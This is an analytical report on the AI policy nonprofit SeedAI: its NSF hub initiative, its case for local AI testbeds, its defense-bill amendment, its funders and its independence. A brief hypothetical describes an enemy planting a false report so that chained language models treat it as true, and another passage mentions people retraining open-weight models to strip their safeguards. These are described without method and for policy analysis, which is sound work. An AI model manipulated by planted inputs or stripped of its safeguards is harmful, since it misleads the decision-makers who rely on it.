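The roadmap has five parts: a national training program for AI educators, common definitions and standards, better connections between local programs, national indicators of AI readiness, and working groups to align AI rules across sectors. SeedAI recommended regional "compute commons" for shared computing at public institutions, with federal seed money to attract state and local funds. It also recommended an NSF study of where computing and data are in short supply.

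### The NSF's AI-Ready America initiative

On March 25, less than eight weeks after the workshop, the NSF announced a funding initiative that was also called AI-Ready America. The NSF plans to fund up to 56 coordination hubs, one for each state and territory and the District of Columbia. Each hub would get up to $1 million a year for three years, with a possible fourth. All 56 would cost up to $168 million over three years, but the first round covers only ten. The Agriculture and Labor departments and the Small Business Administration are partners.

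A national lead will help the hubs share what they learn. The NSF offered up to $5 million a year for this role in its call for proposals, although its page about the initiative lists a maximum of $3 million. The NSF also plans competitions worth $5 million to $10 million each to fill specific gaps.

The initiative has much in common with the workshop report, as slides for applicants from the NSF (2026) make clear.

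| Subject | SeedAI's recommendation | NSF's initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Regional hubs based on trusted local networks | State hubs that draw on existing networks |
| Planning | State and local readiness plans | A strategic plan from each hub |
| Training | Investment in teachers, advisers and other intermediaries | Training and capacity-building through the hubs |
| Measurement | National indicators every two years | Measures proposed by each hub; the first group helps define readiness |
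| Duration | Sustained funding beyond grant cycles | Three years, with a possible fourth |

This does not prove that the workshop shaped the initiative. Eight weeks is very little time to design a national program and get four agencies to agree on it. The two already shared a name, and Michal Ziv-El, the NSF official in charge of the workshop grant, later presented the initiative to applicants. Eight of the nine members of the initiative's working group are on the workshop's participant list. In its announcement, the NSF said the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan had informed the initiative, and did not mention the workshop. But the NSF lists SeedAI's report among the initiative's resources.

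Most likely, the NSF already had a program in mind and used the workshop to gather advice and support. Officials who attended could still have changed details afterward, such as how much the hubs should rely on existing networks. An earlier draft of the call for proposals would show what changed, but none has turned up.

SeedAI's influence on at least one applicant is easier to show. *State of Arkansas AI Coordination Hub* (McDonald, Fowler and McGough, 2026), presented at a meeting on April 20, describes the state's plans. One slide described existing trusted networks as infrastructure for AI readiness, which was the workshop's main finding. It also showed the logos of organizations that SeedAI had named or that had taken part in the workshop. The state's Department of Commerce would lead the bid. The hub would keep a public list of training and other resources, write a state plan and bring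 local groups together.

Arkansas officials said providing training directly was outside the hub's scope. SeedAI's first recommendation for states had been to pay for staff, training and equipment within the trusted networks, so under the Arkansas plan much of that money would have to come from elsewhere.

Full proposals for the first ten hubs were due on July 16. No record of awards for the hubs or the national lead has been found. Arkansas officials expected hub decisions six to twelve months after the deadline and thought the state's funding would probably start in July 2027.

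## SeedAI's policy work, its funders and its case on AI governance

The state hubs and the national computing portal would mainly help people use AI. Since 2022, Carson has argued that the same computers, data and local contacts could also help the government regulate AI.

### From local testing to better rules

Carson's argument starts with the context in which AI is used. In the 2022 talk that Quorum published, he described a panel on testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that was writing guidelines for managing AI risks. He said the panelists overwhelmingly stressed that where and how people apply the technology matters most. For example, a chatbot's wrong answer may be harmless in a game but serious in a benefits office.

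He thought existing law should deal with clear cases such as housing discrimination. In other cases, he doubted that broad rules would work without a closer look at each use. When the host asked about the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, he agreed that AI should be safe and trustworthy and that people should probably have some recourse, but he was not sure that every case needed a human to decide it.

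Carson also argued that people in different places notice different harms, as he had found when others raised concerns he had never considered. He therefore wanted testbeds where companies, nonprofits, standards experts and government bodies could study a language model in a realistic setting. Businesses could use the same computers, data and staff to develop products, so he hoped neither safety advocates nor companies would see the testbeds as serving only the other.

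Testbeds would also let researchers measure problems that people notice. If a teacher saw that a chatbot gave worse answers in Spanish than in English, researchers could ask it the same questions many times in both languages and measure the difference. That would be more useful to a regulator than one complaint. In its 2023 profile for SXSW, SeedAI called for "frameworks and environments" for evaluating both AI and the policies that govern it.

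In his 2023 statement to the Senate, Carson proposed a "National AI Advisory Committee 2.0," named after an existing federal committee, to get this evidence to the people writing the rules. He expected outside auditors to do much of the work of understanding advanced AI. The new body would collect their findings, along with companies' disclosures and the results of government inquiries. Carson wanted community members to help guide how research and regulation informed each other. He did not say who would appoint the members, how auditors would get access to companies' models, or whether any agency would have to act on the findings.

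Carson also saw the NAIRR as a protected place for safety research. Agencies, universities and companies could share confidential information there, and researchers could study models under controlled conditions. This would matter most if it became too dangerous to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run or alter it. The NAIRR could then be a "semi-public environment" for studying problems such as people retraining a model to remove its safeguards.

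The first two steps are the most convincing. The third has a practical difficulty that came up on the NIST panel. One panelist would never agree to validate a large language model, and another thought the model would be obsolete before anyone finished validating it. Carson was frustrated that the panel then moved on, but a local testbed would face the same problem. The last step, from better evidence to better rules, depends on legislators, who vote for many reasons besides evidence. Carson had worked for a legislator, and his advice on educating them begins with those other reasons.

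### How Carson teaches policymakers

Carson said in the 2022 talk that some congressional staff love technology and will happily meet any expert, but they cover a dozen other subjects and rarely know AI in depth. Others want a working knowledge of AI and a sense of how it could help with something they are already doing. Staff with no interest in AI need to see a clear benefit for their boss, their district or their own career, and bringing a company's director of research to meet them may not help at all.

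Carson wanted explanations to be "crackable and then accurate," meaning that a listener should quickly grasp what the technology is and why it matters. This is sensible advice for a busy office, but a listener who knows little about AI will struggle to tell when a simple explanation leaves out something important. Carson had been in that position as his office's AI specialist, when he was embarrassed by how little he knew compared with visiting experts and tried to seem smart.

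At Nvidia, Carson banned his colleagues from telling congressional staff to "please use this as a resource," because he had heard the phrase about 50 times a week. He preferred to help groups that staff already relied on, such as the Congressional AI Caucus and the Congressional Tech Staff Association.

Carson also advised finding people in a member's district who already do something close to what the member wants to do. This is harder than bringing a constituent to a meeting, because someone has to look for them. The AI Across America meetings gave SeedAI a way to find them, so its local work also helps its work in Congress.

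Finally, he favored small provisions, such as a change to how an agency tests a system or which agencies take part in a program. He thought these could have unusually large effects in a young field and attract less partisan fighting. He also thought that if the early work was good, the legislative process would need little further effort. He guessed that lobbying had never taken up more than about 3 percent of his time.

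That figure depends on a narrow definition of lobbying, since much of the talk was about how to get provisions into law. The method also suits some questions better than others. Members of both parties can agree fairly easily to a study or a training program, but it is harder to find a small provision that both would accept on whether the government may stop a company from releasing a model.

### The defense-bill amendment

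Carson's most detailed example of this method is an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Congress treats the act as a bill that must pass, so members attach proposals to it that might fail alone. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the act as one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy.

In his February 2025 talk, Carson dated the idea to about 2017. He thought studying AI in military systems would be an especially demanding security test because those systems face determined and inventive attackers. He wanted the Pentagon to ask what risks arise when several language models interact to help people make decisions while an enemy tries to interfere.

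For example, one model might summarize intelligence reports, a second might rank the threats, and a third might recommend a response. If an enemy planted a false report, the first model could summarize it as true, and the other two might then base their output on that summary. Testing each model alone could miss this problem.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had asked about the subject, and Carson's group got him to push the amendment. It would have assigned the work to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The amendment nearly passed, but DARPA objected. Carson concluded that DARPA dislikes being told what to study and taking on questions that others have already worked on. His group tried again the next year, without success.

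In the third year, 2023, the Senate was holding its AI forums, and people had begun to think about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. This time Carson's group directed the amendment to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, another part of the Pentagon, and it passed. He said the effort took three years, so the main campaign must have begun well after he had the idea.

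Carson did not give the provision's name or number. The best match is in the fiscal 2024 defense act, which became law on December 22, 2023. AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023) lists a required study of military AI's vulnerabilities. An earlier Senate package required the office Carson named to analyze such vulnerabilities with DARPA and other agencies, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Senate FY2024 NDAA Amendments Require Department of Defense to Address AI Threats*.

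The date, subject and office fit. But the package's sponsors were Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, not Khanna, and neither summary mentions interacting language models. If this is Carson's provision, his question may have become much broader by the time it passed.

Carson later learned that DARPA had started a program on the subject. He said this was "in large part" because his group had pushed for three years, and he concluded that a campaign can change what an agency does even if the final law is imperfect. He also said DARPA had begun thinking about the question without telling him. The campaign could have prompted that, but DARPA could also have reached the idea by itself as AI agents became more common.

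He did not name the program either. It may have been SABER, a DARPA project to find ways of assessing how vulnerable battlefield AI is to attack. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025) reported in April that companies had until June 3 to submit proposals. That was close to the time of Carson's talk, but none of the sources found connects SABER with him or his amendment.

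### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Apart from supporting the NAIRR, SeedAI has taken its clearest legislative positions on training and research. In 2024 Wilson endorsed the Expanding AI Voices Act, which would expand an NSF program to build research capacity at historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and other institutions that serve minority students. He also endorsed the Workforce for AI Trust Act, which would train people from several disciplines to develop and deploy AI safely.

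Wilson told senators that public red-teaming was a useful addition to companies' internal tests but could not replace them. SeedAI later received a grant to work on testing and evaluation policy, but the grant description does not include which policies SeedAI favored.

Carson's interest in AI for science has centered on the American Science Acceleration Project. The project's sponsors are Senators Heinrich, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, according to *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, from Heinrich's office. They want to use AI to speed up work in fields such as medicine, energy and agriculture. The project would give SeedAI another argument for shared computing, since scientists outside the richest universities would need computers to take part.

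In March 2026, the legal publication Lawfare released a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode on the longer-term foundations of AI policy (Frazier, Watney and Carson, 2026). Kevin Frazier hosted Carson and Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Watney and Carson explained why research funding, immigration policy, public computing and expertise in Congress might matter more than rules that attract headlines. The discussion also raised the possibility that many failures of AI governance come from weak institutions, even when officials mean well.

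This fits Carson's earlier argument that an agency will make poor use of safety test results if no one there can interpret them. But institutions take years to build, and some decisions about AI must be made sooner.

Congress now faces such a decision over the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock called the bill the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would preempt, or override, a wide range of state AI laws.

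SeedAI has no known position on preemption or the bill's frontier rules. It invited Alabama officials to discuss state and city governance at its October 2026 meeting, which suggests it sees a role for states. But it could still want federal law to prevail over state law on frontier models.

Carson came closest to giving a view on frontier oversight in a 2025 talk, when he remarked on SB 1047, a California bill to regulate developers of the most powerful models. He used it as an example of a proposal that began with a very broad question. He also said such bills meet strong resistance because they affect an existing private industry, and he mentioned the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He was giving advice about tactics and did not say whether SB 1047 should have become law.

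### Who pays for SeedAI

SeedAI's contributions rose from $203,000 in 2022 to about $1.5 million in 2023 and $2.6 million in 2024, according to the tax return published by Civic Intelligence. The 2024 total included no government grants. The public copy omits the donors' names, so most information about individual donors comes from the donors themselves.

SeedAI's largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with it, lists a $1.5 million grant for SeedAI to hire senior operations staff, hold events and form a "policy shop" that would develop proposals and answer requests from policymakers.

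Good Ventures does not date the grant, and reports that it was made in April 2024 are unconfirmed. The tax return does support 2024, however. SeedAI's total contributions in 2023 were slightly less than $1.5 million, so it can't have recorded the whole grant that year. Its spending on salaries and benefits also rose from about $125,000 in 2023 to $826,000 in 2024, as one would expect if it had just received money to hire people.

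The second grant, of $1,610,178, came in March 2025. Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* (2025) says the money would support all of SeedAI's work, including policy on testing and evaluation. It also mentions "differential development," which means speeding up technologies that reduce risks or make society more resilient. The two grants total $3.1 million, compared with the $4.3 million SeedAI received from all donors between its founding and the end of 2024.

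Company support is harder to total because SeedAI has not published a list of corporate gifts. T-Mobile and Google sponsored the Houston testing event, and several AI companies provided models for DEF CON. The NSF and the Sloan Foundation paid for the 2026 workshop.

SeedAI spent $2.3 million in 2024. Apart from staff, its largest costs were contractors, at $658,000, and events, at $389,000. It gave $37,500 in grants to other organizations.

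SeedAI also owed Carson $411,669 that he had lent it. He had put his own money at risk and depended on SeedAI's future fundraising to get it back. SeedAI's debts exceeded its assets by $123,005, down from three times that a year earlier. Carson's salary was $190,000.

### Independence and nonpartisanship

Open Philanthropy made both grants under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. Ohio State's *Event Recap* says the funder has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, and that its current AI program funds technical safety research, governance work and capacity-building. Open Philanthropy can therefore influence which problems policy groups have the staff to study. This concern about relying on one large funder applies to many groups besides SeedAI.

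SeedAI's ties to AI companies raise a similar concern. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was still the board's secretary in 2024. He was unpaid and had one of six votes, but Anthropic has a direct interest in how Congress regulates advanced AI. In the 2022 talk, Carson recommended a board member's newsletter, almost certainly Clark's, as the best way to keep up with AI. Carson disclosed the board connection, but a congressional aide who followed the advice would be learning about AI from an executive of a company that Congress might regulate.

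Carson's best reply is that his main ideas came before the funding. He was promoting testbeds in 2022 and outside auditors in 2023, and the defense amendment became law before the likely date of the first grant. Open Philanthropy seems more likely to have chosen SeedAI because it liked this work than to have changed Carson's mind with its money. But a funder can influence an organization without changing its founder's mind, because paying for policy work makes policy a larger part of what the organization does.

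In 2022 Carson also argued that a nonprofit has more freedom than a company, because it has no shareholders and can change its opinion when someone offers a good reason. He said he would welcome $100 million worth of equipment from a company with a good plan, provided it worked with others and did not try to take control. Those conditions are reasonable for a shared project, but they would not prevent a policy group from becoming reluctant to criticize a company it hoped would give again.

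The evidence that SeedAI is nonpartisan is stronger. Carson worked for a Republican and took his amendment to a Democrat, and the Senate package that probably included it had two sponsors from each party. SeedAI reported no lobbying or campaign activity in 2024. Wilson's testimony shows that it takes sides on bills, but tax law does not count testimony that a committee requests as lobbying. This does not show whether SeedAI is independent of its funders, since AI companies and large foundations also work with both parties.

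SeedAI has its accounts audited and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it told the tax authorities that it did not make the policy, its governing documents or its financial statements public. Publishing the policy and a list of major donors would take little effort and would let readers check for conflicts of interest.

### Wider access and the most powerful models

Carson's case for local testing works best for harms that depend on context, such as a chatbot that misleads people about their rights in one state. It works less well for a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, because that ability is dangerous almost anywhere. Bullock wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model had "unprecedented cyber capabilities" and that the policy debate had shifted remarkably since the company announced it in April 2026. Teaching more people to use and test AI would not control which models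 a company builds or whom it allows to use them.

Wider access could even add to the danger. In 2023 Carson wanted public testing platforms to focus on models with openly available weights, so that colleges and communities could adapt them without depending on one company. He also hoped that public rankings would encourage open-source developers to compete on safety. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, and someone else may remove the safeguards. GovAI's page *Elizabeth Seger* lists a study she wrote with colleagues on the risks and benefits of openly releasing highly capable models, and on other ways to get the same benefits. The study does not address SeedAI.

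Carson had partly anticipated this problem. He intended his semi-public research environment for models too risky to release, and researchers there could test a model without being able to copy it. Students and community groups could use weaker open models, which are good enough for learning how AI fails. SeedAI could therefore widen access without asking for the most dangerous systems to be made public.

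But someone would have to decide which models were too dangerous to release, and be able to enforce the decision. Carson did not propose a threshold or say who should set it. The NAIRR could give researchers a safe place to study a risky model, but it could not force a company to put the model there.
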